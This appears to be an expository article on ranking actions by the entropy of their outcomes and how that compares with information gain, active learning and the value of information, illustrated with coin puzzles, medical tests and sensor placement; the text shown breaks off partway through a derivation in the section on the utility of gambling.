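# Choosing actions by the entropy of their outcomes, and how this relates to seeking information and keeping options open

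## What the entropy of an outcome measures

Some theories of choice rank actions by how unpredictable their outcomes are, rather than by how good those outcomes are. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy, which Shannon (1948) developed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* for telegraph and telephone engineering. Versions of this approach appear in experimental design, physics and robot training. An experiment with an unpredictable result usually teaches more than one with a foregone result, and a position that leads to many different futures keeps options open. But a roulette wheel is also unpredictable, and watching one teaches nothing and opens no options. Whether high entropy is a good reason to act depends on the source of the unpredictability, and telling the sources apart takes a little mathematics.

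### Actions, outcomes and expected utility

An agent is anything that chooses: a person, an animal, a program. Each of its actions *a* can lead to several outcomes *o*, and the agent gives each outcome a conditional probability p(o|a), the probability of *o* if it performs *a*. A utility u(o) is a number for how good the outcome is by the agent's lights. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, with the probabilities as weights:

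EU(a) = Σ p(o|a) · u(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes the standard theory of rational choice as "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* works through an expected utility calculation for a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose a pass is worth 10 and a fail 0, studying costs 2, and the chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.4 without. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and not studying has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the student should study. A student who chose the action with the less predictable outcome would not study, because the exam result is harder to predict when the chance of passing is 0.4 than when it is 0.9.

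### Shannon entropy

An outcome with probability p carries a surprise of log₂(1/p): nothing for a certainty, more for a rarity. Outcome entropy is the average surprise over everything the action might lead to:

H(O|a) = Σ p(o|a) · log₂(1/p(o|a))

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A sure outcome has 1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and a fair coin has ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. If pressing a button turns on one of eight lights, each equally likely, the outcome entropy is 8 × ⅛ × log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which light is on. The entropy of the exam result is 0.47 bits for the student who studies and 0.97 bits for the one who does not.

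Shannon's reasons for using a logarithm were largely practical. Adding one relay, a switch with two stable positions, doubles the number of states a group of relays can be in but adds 1 to the base-2 logarithm of that number, so the measure is proportional to the number of relays. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

Shannon also proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only this formula meets three requirements. Entropy must change continuously with the probabilities, and it must grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. It must also follow a grouping rule, which is the requirement used most in what follows. When a choice is split into two steps, the total entropy must equal the entropy of the first step plus the average entropy of the second. Three outcomes with probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙ illustrate the rule.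 One can first ask whether the ½ outcome occurs (1 bit) and then, in the half of cases where it does not, ask which of the other two does (0.918 bits). The total is 1 + ½ × 0.918 = 1.459 bits, the same as the direct formula gives.

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on their utilities or the distances between them. A fair gamble between $0 and $1 has 1 bit of entropy, and so does a fair gamble between $0 and $1 million. Someone who cares about the difference between the amounts needs a different measure. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) gives a way to find one. It defines uncertainty as the loss an agent expects when it makes the best decision its beliefs allow. If the task is to state a single number and the penalty is the squared error, that loss is the variance. If the task is to state probabilities and the penalty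 is the logarithm of one over the probability given to the actual outcome, that loss is the entropy. So entropy is the natural measure for a forecaster scored by this logarithmic rule, but not for everyone who wants to measure spread.

### Conditional entropy and mutual information

*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) has a convenient example. A friend picks one of two coins with equal probability and tosses it. One coin is fair and the other lands heads 99 times in 100. An onlooker who does not know which coin it is expects heads with probability 0.745, which makes 0.82 bits of entropy. The friend knows the coin, and so faces 1 bit if it is the fair one and 0.08 bits if it is the biased one. The average of those two is 0.54 bits, and this average is the conditional entropy of the toss X given the coin C:

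H(X|C) = Σ p(c) · H(X|C = c)

Knowing the coin is therefore worth 0.82 − 0.54 = 0.28 bits to someone predicting the toss. That difference is the mutual information between toss and coin:

I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C) = H(C) − H(C|X)

The second equality holds because mutual information is symmetric. On average, seeing the toss reduces uncertainty about the coin by as much as knowing the coin reduces uncertainty about the toss. The onlooker starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin it is. After tails, the coin is fair with probability 0.98, and after heads, with probability about one in three. Weighting each result by its probability, an average of 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain after the toss, so the toss reduces uncertainty by 0.28 bits.

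### What a single action can teach

Now let F stand for some fact that the agent does not know and that its action will not change, such as which coin is on the table. By the grouping rule, the joint entropy of fact and outcome is the same whichever of the two comes first:

H(F) + H(O|F,a) = H(O|a) + H(F|O,a)

Moving one term across gives the fixed-action identity:

H(O|a) = [H(F) − H(F|O,a)] + H(O|F,a)

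The bracket is the information gain, which is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about F from seeing the outcome. The last term is the unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew F. This remainder is the noise entropy if F covers every fact about how the world works that bears on the outcome. Otherwise, some of it is ignorance that another test could remove.

Machine-learning researchers use the same sum to split the uncertainty of a prediction into an "epistemic" part (from lack of knowledge) and an "aleatoric" part (from chance). Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call the equation a trivial result of information theory and object only to how people interpret its terms.

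An example with two coins from *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the division matters. The agent knows that one coin is fair and that the other has either two heads or two tails. It gives each of those two possibilities a credence (a degree of belief) of one half. The agent therefore predicts 50:50 for a single toss of either coin, and both coins have 1 bit of outcome entropy. The table adds the friend's coin and a coin whose bias the agent knows nothing about, so it treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

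| Coin | Outcome entropy of one toss (bits) | Information gain | Noise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trick | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Friend's | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Unknown bias | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Only the trick coin is worth testing. Suppose the agent earns a point for every head in 100 tosses. Tossing only the fair coin earns 50 points on average. Osband and colleagues recommend tossing the trick coin once, then continuing with it if it lands heads and switching permanently to the fair coin if it lands tails. This policy earns about 75 points on average. A rule based only on the entropy of a single toss cannot lead the agent to this policy, because that entropy is the same for both coins.

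Looking further ahead makes such a rule worse. Two tosses of the fair coin have four equally likely results, which gives 2 bits of entropy, while two tosses of the trick coin still have only two possible results and 1 bit. Over 100 tosses, the fair coin scores 100 bits and the trick coin scores 1, so the rule strongly favors the fair coin even though we learn nothing by tossing it. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) gives a similar example with unequal odds. One forecaster thinks a coin lands heads two times in three. Another is two-thirds sure that it always lands heads, and otherwise expects only tails. Both give the same probability of heads for any single toss, but the first gives five tails in a row a probability of 1 in 243, and the second gives it 1 in 3.

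The information-gain column measures how much an agent can expect to learn from one test, not how much it has left to learn. An agent that knows nothing about a coin's bias gets 0.28 bits from one toss, while an agent that already knows its coin is either two-headed or two-tailed gets a full bit. Wimmer and colleagues consider this a defect and argue that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than lack of knowledge. For choosing what to do next, it seems more like an advantage, because one toss settles which trick coin the agent has but leaves the other coin's bias mostly uncertain.

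The division also depends on the agent's beliefs. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that the noise term a model computes only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and that the estimate can be badly wrong. An agent with a poor model can mistake noise for something learnable.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a world with two places to look. A hidden bit determines what an agent sees in one place, and the other shows fair coin flips unrelated to the bit. A look in either place has an outcome entropy of 1 bit. The agent also has 1 bit of uncertainty about the informative place, all of it due to ignorance. A single look there removes this uncertainty, but a million observations of the coin flips leave it unchanged. Information gain therefore depends on both the action and the fact to be learned. That a fact is learnable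 in principle is little evidence that a given action will reveal it.

### What an agent can control

So far the action has been fixed. An agent that varies its actions, choosing each with some probability p(a), faces an overall distribution of outcomes whose entropy H(O) reflects its own choices as well as the world's response. The definition of mutual information, with the action A in the place of the coin, gives the varied-action identity:

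H(O) = I(A;O) + H(O|A)

The last term is the average of H(O|a) over the actions. The mutual information measures how much the action determines the outcome. Empowerment is its largest value over all ways of choosing the actions. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the identity with an agent that moves up, down, left or right on a grid. From a central cell, four equally likely moves lead to four different cells, so the next position has 2 bits of entropy. Each move has only one possible result, so all 2 bits are mutual information.

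Chance reduces this control. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, give an example that can be pictured as a counter. The agent adds 1 to the counter with probability ⅓, and then the machine flips a fair coin to add 0 or 1. The counter ends at 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ⅓, ½ and ⅙, so its entropy is 1.459 bits. The machine contributes 1 bit whatever the agent does, so the agent's influence accounts for the other 0.459 bits.

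Because mutual information is symmetric, the control term I(A;O) also equals H(A) − H(A|O), so it can never exceed H(A), the entropy of the agent's policy. An agent that always takes the same action scores zero, however strongly that action affects the outcome. Part of what looks like control in the varied-action identity is therefore the effect of the agent's own randomness on the outcome.

Averaging the fixed-action identity over the actions and substituting it into the varied-action identity puts all the parts into one sum:

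H(O) = I(A;O) + average information gain + average noise entropy

If the agent picks the fair coin or the trick coin at random, and the outcome records both the coin and the side that lands up, there are four equally likely outcomes, so the total entropy is 2 bits. One bit comes from the agent's choice of coin. Half a bit is what the agent learns, since it picks the trick coin half the time and learns a full bit when it does. The remaining half bit is noise from the fair coin. Rewarding total entropy gives the same reward per bit for all three.

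### How the description changes the number

The entropy of an action's outcome depends on which outcomes the agent counts as different. By the grouping rule, splitting an outcome of probability p into two equally likely variants adds p bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy if the agent records only heads or tails. If it also records whether a head lands upright or upside down, and these are equally likely, the probabilities become ½, ¼ and ¼ and the entropy rises to 1.5 bits. Recording less detail lowers the entropy. If four of the eight lights are red and four are green, and the agent records only the color, pressing the button has an entropy of 1 bit instead of 3.

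The choice of how to describe outcomes can reverse a ranking. If the only outcome of dropping a vase is "broken", the entropy is 0 bits, which ranks below the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. If the agent distinguishes 1,024 equally likely patterns of shards, the entropy is 10 bits, as much as ten tosses. The formula doesn't determine which description is correct. Information gain is much less sensitive to this choice. Detail that has no bearing on the unknown fact adds only to the noise term, so counting shards doesn't make breaking the vase more informative.

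For continuous quantities such as length, entropy is calculated with an integral instead of a sum, and the result depends on the units. A position that is equally likely to be anywhere along one meter has an entropy of 0 bits in meters, 6.6 bits in centimeters and about −10 bits in kilometers. As Shannon noted, continuous entropy measures randomness relative to a coordinate system. Switching from meters to centimeters shifts every action's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, but a change of scale that stretches some regions more than others can change how the actions rank. Suppose one action yields a weight equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 2 kilograms, and another yields a weight equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 12. The second has 1 bit more entropy than the first in kilograms, but 1.9 bits less on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal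 ratios.

Mutual information doesn't have this problem, because it is a difference between two entropies and the change of scale cancels. But Belikov shows that it is infinite when an agent can choose a continuous action and the outcome reveals that action exactly. The remedies are to limit the range of actions and to add noise to what the agent observes, and both make the score depend on the designer's assumptions.

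### Doing and observing

Every formula above relies on the probability of an outcome "if" the agent acts, which can mean either that the action is observed or that the agent brings it about. Suppose storms come on half of all days, and a barometer's needle drops before 90 percent of storms and before 10 percent of calm days. Seeing a low needle reduces the entropy of the weather from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, but pushing the needle down with a finger leaves it at 1 bit. The mutual information between needle and weather is 0.53 bits, and an agent that took this as a measure of control would wrongly conclude that moving the needle gives it about half a bit of control over storms.

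Ranking actions requires the probabilities under an intervention, in which the agent sets the variable itself, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. The standard notation is H(O|do(A = a)). Simoes and colleagues warn that ordinary information measures can mislead about causes when two variables share a hidden common cause, as a barometer's needle and a storm share air pressure. They also prove that setting one variable can increase the entropy of another, although learning its value never does so on average. For example, switching off a thermostat makes a room's temperature harder to predict. The varied-action identity still holds if all its terms describe the same experiment, in which the agent draws its action at random, independently of everything else, and then performs it.

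Philosophers still dispute whether a general theory of choice should judge an act by what it indicates, as evidential decision theory does, or by what it brings about, as causal decision theory does. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that there are cases that count against each. The dispute matters less for outcome entropy, because the proposals that reward it do so for what the agent can find out or bring about by acting, and a correlation that disappears when the agent intervenes helps with neither.

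## The twelve-coin puzzle and the choice of informative tests

Outcome entropy works best as a guide when an agent has a question to answer and can choose among noiseless tests. The twelve-coin puzzle is a well-known example. Eleven of the coins weigh the same, and the twelfth is either heavier or lighter. The only instrument is a two-pan balance, which shows whether the left side is heavier, the right side is heavier, or the two are equal. The task is to find the odd coin, and whether it is heavy or light, in as few weighings as possible. David MacKay's textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) discusses the puzzle at length, and Boulder Theoretical Biophysics' *Neuroscience Mini-course* (2019) sets it as an exercise in maximizing the entropy of the weighings.

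### Three weighings

Any of the twelve coins may be the odd one, and it may be heavy or light, so there are 24 hypotheses. If they are equally likely, the solver starts with log₂ 24 = 4.585 bits of uncertainty. A weighing has three possible results, so it can remove at most log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits on average. Two weighings have nine possible sequences of results, too few to separate 24 hypotheses. Three weighings have 27, which is enough only if each weighing splits the remaining hypotheses almost evenly among its three results.

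Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh list the odds of each outcome for every first weighing with equal numbers of coins in the pans. With five against five, for example, the left pan is heavier under ten hypotheses (a heavy coin on the left or a light one on the right), the right pan is heavier under ten, and the pans are level under four. These odds determine the entropy of each weighing.

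| First weighing | Left heavier, right heavier, level | Outcome entropy (bits) | Most hypotheses that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 2, 2, 20 out of 24 | 0.817 | 20 |
| 2 against 2 | 4, 4, 16 | 1.252 | 16 |
| 3 against 3 | 6, 6, 12 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 4 against 4 | 8, 8, 8 | 1.585 | 8 |
| 5 against 5 | 10, 10, 4 | 1.483 | 10 |
| 6 against 6 | 12, 12, 0 | 1 | 12 |

Weighing four coins against four has the highest entropy. It is also the only opening in the table that guarantees a solution in three weighings, because the two remaining weighings can separate at most nine hypotheses and every other opening may leave ten or more. Many people first think of weighing six against six, which has only two possible results because the pans can't balance.

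With the coins numbered 1 to 12, the first weighing compares 1–4 with 5–8. If they balance, those eight coins are genuine and the odd coin is among 9–12. The second weighing then compares 9, 10 and 11 with 1, 2 and 3. If these balance too, coin 12 is odd, and weighing it against any other coin shows whether it is heavy or light. If 9, 10 and 11 are heavier, one of them is heavy, and the third weighing compares 9 with 10. The odd coin is the heavier of the two, or 11 if they balance. If 9, 10 and 11 are lighter, the same weighing finds the light coin.

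Suppose instead that 1–4 are heavier than 5–8. Then one of 1–4 is heavy or one of 5–8 is light. Weigh 1, 2 and 6 against 3, 4 and 5. If the left pan is heavier, the odd coin is 1 or 2 (heavy) or 5 (light), and weighing 1 against 2 shows which. If the right pan is heavier, the odd coin is 3 or 4 (heavy) or 6 (light), and weighing 3 against 4 shows which. If the pans balance, 7 or 8 is light, and weighing them against each other shows which. If 5–8 are heavier at the start, the same steps work with the roles of the two groups exchanged.

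The second weighing always splits eight hypotheses into groups of three, three and two. Its entropy is 1.561 bits, the most possible with eight equally likely hypotheses. The third weighing's entropy is 1.585 bits when three hypotheses remain and 1 bit when two remain, or 1.439 bits on average. With that average for the third, the entropies of the three weighings add up to 4.585 bits, as the grouping rule requires.

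Picking the highest-entropy weighing at each step is a greedy method, because it considers only the next result. Planning a whole sequence of tests is NP-hard in general, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) cites results that the greedy choice can come close to the best plan, though it isn't guaranteed to match it. Counting bits also can't prove that a plan exists. Thirteen coins give 26 hypotheses, fewer than the 27 possible outcomes of three weighings, but three weighings aren't always enough. Weighing four against four leaves ten hypotheses if the pans are level, and five against five leaves ten if they are not, while the two remaining weighings can distinguish at most nine.

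### Lindley's measure of an experiment

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure for experiments in general, including the weighings. Before the experiment, the experimenter has a prior, which gives probabilities to the possible values of an unknown quantity. The result changes these probabilities to the posterior. Lindley's measure is the average fall in entropy from prior to posterior, which is the information gain in the fixed-action identity.

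The averaging matters because a single result can leave the experimenter less certain than before. For example, a doctor might test for a disease that one patient in ten has, using a test that is right nine times in ten whether or not the patient is ill. Before the test, the doctor has 0.469 bits of uncertainty. A positive result raises the probability of illness from 0.1 to 0.5 and the uncertainty to 1 bit. A negative result lowers the probability to 0.012 and the uncertainty to 0.095 bits. Since 82 percent of results are negative, the average uncertainty after the test is 0.258 bits, and the information gain is 0.211 bits. The test's outcome entropy is 0.680 bits, so more than two-thirds of it is noise.

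Information gain also depends on the question. Suppose the solver of the coin puzzle wants to know only which coin is odd, not whether it is heavy or light. Weighing six against six then gives no information, because the left pan is as likely to go down as up whichever coin is odd. The 1 bit in the table was only about whether the odd coin is heavy or light. For this narrower question, a weighing reveals only whether the odd coin is on the balance. Weighing three against three gives 1 bit, and four against four gives 0.918 bits.

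So a greedy solver who maximized information about the coin's identity would begin by weighing three coins against three. That is a mistake, because if the pans balance, six suspects remain, and two weighings can be sure of finding the odd coin among at most five. Maximizing plain outcome entropy gives the right opening here, even though information about identity is the more carefully targeted measure. A one-step measure can therefore correctly pick the most informative next test and still lead to a bad plan.

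Houlsby and colleagues divide the unknowns into parameters of interest and "nuisance" parameters, and average over the nuisance parameters so that the formula measures only information about the parameters of interest. Uncertainty about a nuisance parameter then acts as noise, even if another test could remove that uncertainty.

### When maximum entropy means maximum information

Outcome entropy is information gain plus noise entropy. If the noise entropy is the same for every test, ranking the tests by outcome entropy gives the same order as ranking them by information gain. This holds for the weighings when the question is both which coin is odd and whether it is heavy or light, because their noise entropy is then always zero.

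In 1987, Michael Shewry and Henry Wynn applied the idea to placing measuring stations, and *Notes on Maximum Entropy Design* (Wiens, 2019) traces the name "maximum entropy sampling" to their paper. Suppose an agency wants to know the rainfall at a hundred sites but can afford only ten gauges. The joint entropy of all hundred readings is fixed, and by the grouping rule it equals the entropy of the ten readings the agency takes plus the average entropy of the other ninety once those ten are known. The ten sites whose readings have the highest joint entropy therefore leave the least uncertainty about the rest.

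When the readings follow a joint normal distribution, the set of sites with the highest entropy is the one whose covariance matrix has the largest determinant. For two sites with equal variances scaled to 1 and correlation ρ, that determinant is 1 − ρ². It is 0.19 for neighboring gauges with a correlation of 0.9 and 0.99 for distant gauges with a correlation of 0.1, so the distant pair has 1.19 bits more entropy. The rule spreads gauges out because a reading is easy to predict from one taken nearby. Ko, Lee and Queyranne proved in *An Exact Algorithm for Maximum Entropy Sampling* (1995) that finding the best set is NP-hard. The method is still in ordinary use, and JMP's *Maximum Entropy* (2024), a help page for a commercial statistics package, describes designs of this kind.

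Sebastiani and Wynn (2000), in *Maximum entropy sampling and optimal Bayesian experimental design*, extended the argument from unmeasured sites to unknown parameters. They showed that, under conditions that cover linear and non-linear regression models, the design with the highest outcome entropy also leaves the least expected uncertainty about the parameters. The experimenter can therefore choose a design without computing a posterior for every possible result.

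Suppose an experimenter wants to find how fast a metal bar expands when heated. The reading is the unknown rate multiplied by the rise in temperature, plus a measurement error. Suppose also that the experimenter's uncertainty about the rate is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that the error is too. A rise of x units gives a reading with variance x² + 1, of which 1 comes from the error, so the information gain is ½ log₂(x² + 1). The gain is 0.5 bits for a rise of 1 and 1.66 bits for a rise of 3. The reading is less predictable for the larger rise, and the experimenter learns more from it.

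Now suppose the instrument becomes less accurate as the temperature rises, so that the error's standard deviation is x². At a rise of 3, the reading has a variance of 90, of which 81 is error. Its outcome entropy is 2.75 bits higher than at a rise of 1, but its information gain has dropped to 0.08 bits. Maximum-entropy sampling would choose the hotter measurement, even though it is now much less informative than the other.

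### When a coin flip beats a good test

This failure can occur with only two options. Suppose a mechanic thinks a fuse has blown with probability 0.316 and can find out for certain by looking. The outcome of looking has an entropy of 0.9 bits, all of which is information gain. Tossing a fair coin has an outcome entropy of 1 bit but gives no information about the fuse. A mechanic who always chooses the option with the higher outcome entropy will toss the coin, and will keep tossing it, because tosses don't change either entropy.

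The same problem arises in the coin puzzle if the solver also has a broken balance that shows one of the three readings at random, whatever is in the pans. Every weighing on it has an outcome entropy of 1.585 bits. This ties with the best first weighing on the working balance. The best second weighing on the working balance has at most 1.561 bits, so a solver who maximizes outcome entropy switches to the broken one and never finds the coin. Curiosity-driven learning agents, whose reward formulas Belikov reviews, can fail in similar ways.

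### Disagreement between hypotheses

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, a program chooses which examples to learn from. This is useful where examples are plentiful but labels are expensive, as when a radiologist must read every scan. An obvious way to score each unlabeled example is by the entropy of the program's prediction. Houlsby and colleagues identify this with maximum-entropy sampling and explain that it goes wrong for classification because the amount of noise varies from one input to another, so the equal-noise condition fails.

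Their alternative is Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. The model keeps many settings of its parameters θ in play, each with a probability, and every setting makes its own prediction of the label Y for an input x. The score is

BALD(x) = H(Y|x) − average over θ of H(Y|x,θ)

The first term is the entropy of the pooled prediction. The second is the average entropy of the separate predictions, which estimates the noise. Suppose the pooled prediction for each of two photographs is 50:50 between cat and dog. The first is a clear photograph of an odd-looking animal, and half the parameter settings give "cat" a probability of 0.95 while the other half give it 0.05. Each separate prediction has 0.286 bits of entropy, so the score is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits, and a label would rule out about half the settings. The second photograph is too blurred to read, so every setting gives 0.5.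 Its score is zero because a label would not rule out any settings.

BALD is algebraically the same as Lindley's measure applied to the parameters, but it is easier to calculate. Lindley's form requires a new posterior for each possible label of each candidate, and the entropy of each posterior, which may cover infinitely many parameters. Because mutual information is symmetric, BALD can use the entropies of labels instead, and the entropy of a yes-or-no label takes one line of arithmetic.

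Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other methods on three artificial data sets and a range of real ones. Maximum-entropy sampling did badly on an artificial set with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, as did a committee method that counts the votes of sampled hypotheses but ignores how confident each vote is. Maximum-entropy sampling and BALD were equivalent on a checkerboard pattern without noise. They also performed equally well on many of the real data sets, from which the researchers inferred that those sets contained little noise. Over all the classification experiments, BALD needed the fewest labels on average to get close to the accuracy of a model trained on the whole pool. The case against outcome entropy is therefore strongest where noise is large and uneven, while on clean data the simpler rule may work as well as BALD.

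### Can the noise be estimated?

Both terms of the BALD score come from the model, so if the model is wrong, the score will subtract the wrong amount of noise. MacKay warned in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) that such criteria assume the correct hypothesis is among those considered, and that this might be their main weakness. In the coin puzzle, suppose that two coins are odd instead of one, with 1 and 5 heavier than the rest by the same amount. The first weighing is level, so the solver suspects 9–12. In the second, coins 9, 10 and 11 are lighter than 1, 2 and 3, and in the third, 9 and 10 balance. Although each weighing gave its full quota of bits, the solver concludes with complete confidence that coin 11 is light, when it is in fact genuine.

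It has been hard to check whether practical methods can separate ignorance from noise, because nobody knows the true amounts of each in real data. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real data sets and generated the outputs from functions and noise of their own design, so that they could calculate both kinds of uncertainty. They compared these values with the estimates of 17 methods using a rank correlation, which is 1 when an estimate puts the inputs in exactly the right order and 0 when it is unrelated to that order. The methods scored between 0.42 and 0.86 for noise, and between 0.16 and 0.69 for ignorance, the reducible kind of uncertainty, which matters more for choosing tests.

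The shortfall arises partly because most of the methods measure how much a model's hypotheses differ from one another. Hypotheses that are all too simple for the data can agree and still be wrong. Their shared error is reducible, since a better model would remove it, but it produces no disagreement. The estimates followed the spread of plausible functions more closely than they followed the total reducible error.

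An older worry is that the two estimates may be the same quantity. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, but adds that the true quantities can be correlated too, for instance if a model makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous inputs. Wizgall and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between the true noise and the true spread of plausible functions in their data. Most methods' estimates had similar correlations, between 0.33 and 0.57, although one method's two estimates ranked the inputs identically. On this evidence, methods usually do separate the two quantities, though imperfectly, at least for the regression problems tested.

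An inaccurate estimate can still be good enough for making choices. In the setups studied in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, BALD led to better choices of training data than plain predictive entropy, even though predictive entropy was a better estimate of how far a model's uncertainty would fall in the long run. This is probably because BALD more closely tracks how much the next observation will reveal about the parameters, which is what matters when choosing the next example.

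Other researchers have tried to fix particular calculations. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) argues that BatchBALD, which extends the score to many examples at once, can count noise as ignorance and so still select near-duplicates. The paper proposes scoring the uncertainty in the predicted probabilities themselves, leaving out the randomness of the labels. For continuous outputs, where the exact entropies often can't be computed, *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) subtracts an upper bound on the noise from a lower bound on the total uncertainty. The resulting score can't exceed the true disagreement within an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task, so a fair coin can never get a positive score if every model gives it even odds. The guarantee covers only disagreement among the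 models, so it doesn't help if they all share a mistake. The score can also be too low, in which case a learner may pass over a useful test.

Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on data with many human labels per item. Some methods that came first on one task came last on another. Detecting unfamiliar inputs, choosing examples to label and deciding when to withhold a prediction each call for a different score. They conclude that researchers should state which decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to support.

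### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists had made the decision their starting point by the 1960s. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) developed the expected value of sample information, and Ronald Howard (1966) objected that a theory based on probabilities alone can't measure how much an uncertainty matters to someone with a choice to make. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after seeing a test result, minus the expected utility of choosing without it. With d for the available decisions, it is

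V(a) = Σ p(o|a) · max over d of EU(d|o) − max over d of EU(d)

I. J. Good (1967) proved that the expected value of looking at evidence before deciding is never negative for an expected-utility maximizer who can do so for free. This value is zero when the same decision is best whatever the result.

The medical test above has an information gain of 0.211 bits, but its value depends on the treatment. Suppose a patient loses 100 units of utility if the illness is untreated, and the treatment always works but has side effects that reduce every treated patient's utility by the same amount. Without a test, withholding treatment has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units.

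| Cost of side effects | Best choice without the test | Best choice with the test | Expected cost without, with | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treat | Treat after either result | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 30 | Don't treat | Treat only after a positive | 10, 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 60 | Don't treat | Don't treat after either result | 10, 10 | 0 |

If the side effects are mild, treatment is justified even at the 1.2 percent chance of illness that remains after a negative result, and if they are severe, it is not justified even at a 50 percent chance. The doctor learns the same amount in all three cases, but the result changes the treatment only in the middle case, where the test has a value of 3.6 units. A perfectly accurate test for which of four equally common, harmless gene variants the patient carries would have an information gain of 2 bits, nearly ten times as much, but its value would be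 zero because the result would not change the treatment.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that information gain equals the value of information when the task is to state probabilities for the unknown fact and the penalty is logarithmic, so that entropy measures expected loss. Lindley's experimenter, who wants knowledge and has no further decision in view, is in roughly this position. Expected free energy, the criterion used in active inference, combines an information-gain term with a term for preferred outcomes.

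There are practical reasons to choose tests by how many bits they provide, even when the results will be used to make decisions. Houlsby and colleagues point out that a learner may not know in advance which losses it will face, or may have to serve many users with different ones, and that calculating expected losses is often slow. In their experiments, the better of two decision-theoretic methods needed a median of 1.4 more labels than BALD, even though it took much longer to run and, unlike BALD, had access to the test inputs. A scientist exploring a new field is in a similar position to the learner, because most of the decisions that will use the findings lie in the future. The doctor already knows which decision the test will inform, and can calculate the test's value directly.

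## Gambles and menus: what decision theory says about valuing spread

People also seek unpredictable outcomes from which they can learn nothing. A roulette player may enjoy the spin itself, and a hotel guest who doesn't know what will appeal tomorrow may want a menu instead of a fixed breakfast. Decision theorists have formal accounts of both preferences. Entropy appears in the formula for the gambler's preference but isn't needed to explain the guest's, although some measures of freedom of choice use it.

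### Adding entropy to expected utility

The simplest formula for a taste for gambling adds a multiple of outcome entropy to expected utility:

V(a) = EU(a) + c · H(O|a)

The constant c is the utility of one bit. Suppose an agent with c = 0.1 likes apples and oranges equally. It will give up to 0.1 units of utility to have a coin toss decide which fruit it gets. If c were −0.1, it would give up to the same amount to avoid the toss.

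Economists referred to a taste for gambling for over a century but almost never formalized it, according to *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms are the usual foundation of expected utility, wrote in 1944 that nobody could formulate a "specific utility of gambling" without contradiction at that level of the theory.

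J. R. Meginniss made an early attempt in 1976 with a formula that adds an entropy term to an expected-utility term. Meginniss took the probabilities as given and assumed that several unknown functions in the derivation were identical. In *On the Utility of Gambling*, Ng, Luce and Marley weakened both assumptions, but they then needed further axioms to derive the same formula.

Luce, Ng, Marley and Aczél developed a broader theory in *Utility of gambling I* (2008) and *Utility of gambling II* (2008). Their axioms cover preferences among gambles and also joint receipt, which means getting two things together, such as a lottery ticket and $5. They don't assume that a gamble with the same prize on every branch is worth exactly that prize. A coin toss that pays nothing either way can therefore have a value of its own, which is how the theory represents the taste for gambling.

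A further axiom, "segregation", connects gambles to joint receipt. Under this axiom, a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails, received together with a sure $5, is as good as a toss that pays $15 on heads and $5 on tails. An alternative axiom, "duplex decomposition", equates a gamble between two prizes with a pair of independent gambles, one for each prize, after allowing for the extra act of gambling. When the probabilities are known, either axiom leads to a weighted sum of utilities plus an entropy term.

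Entropy appears because the theory breaks a gamble with many branches into two-way gambles. Let T(p) be the value of a two-way gamble with probabilities p and 1 − p and nothing at stake. If a three-way gamble has the same value whichever branch the agent asks about first, then

T(x) + (1 − x) · T(y/(1 − x)) = T(y) + (1 − y) · T(x/(1 − y))

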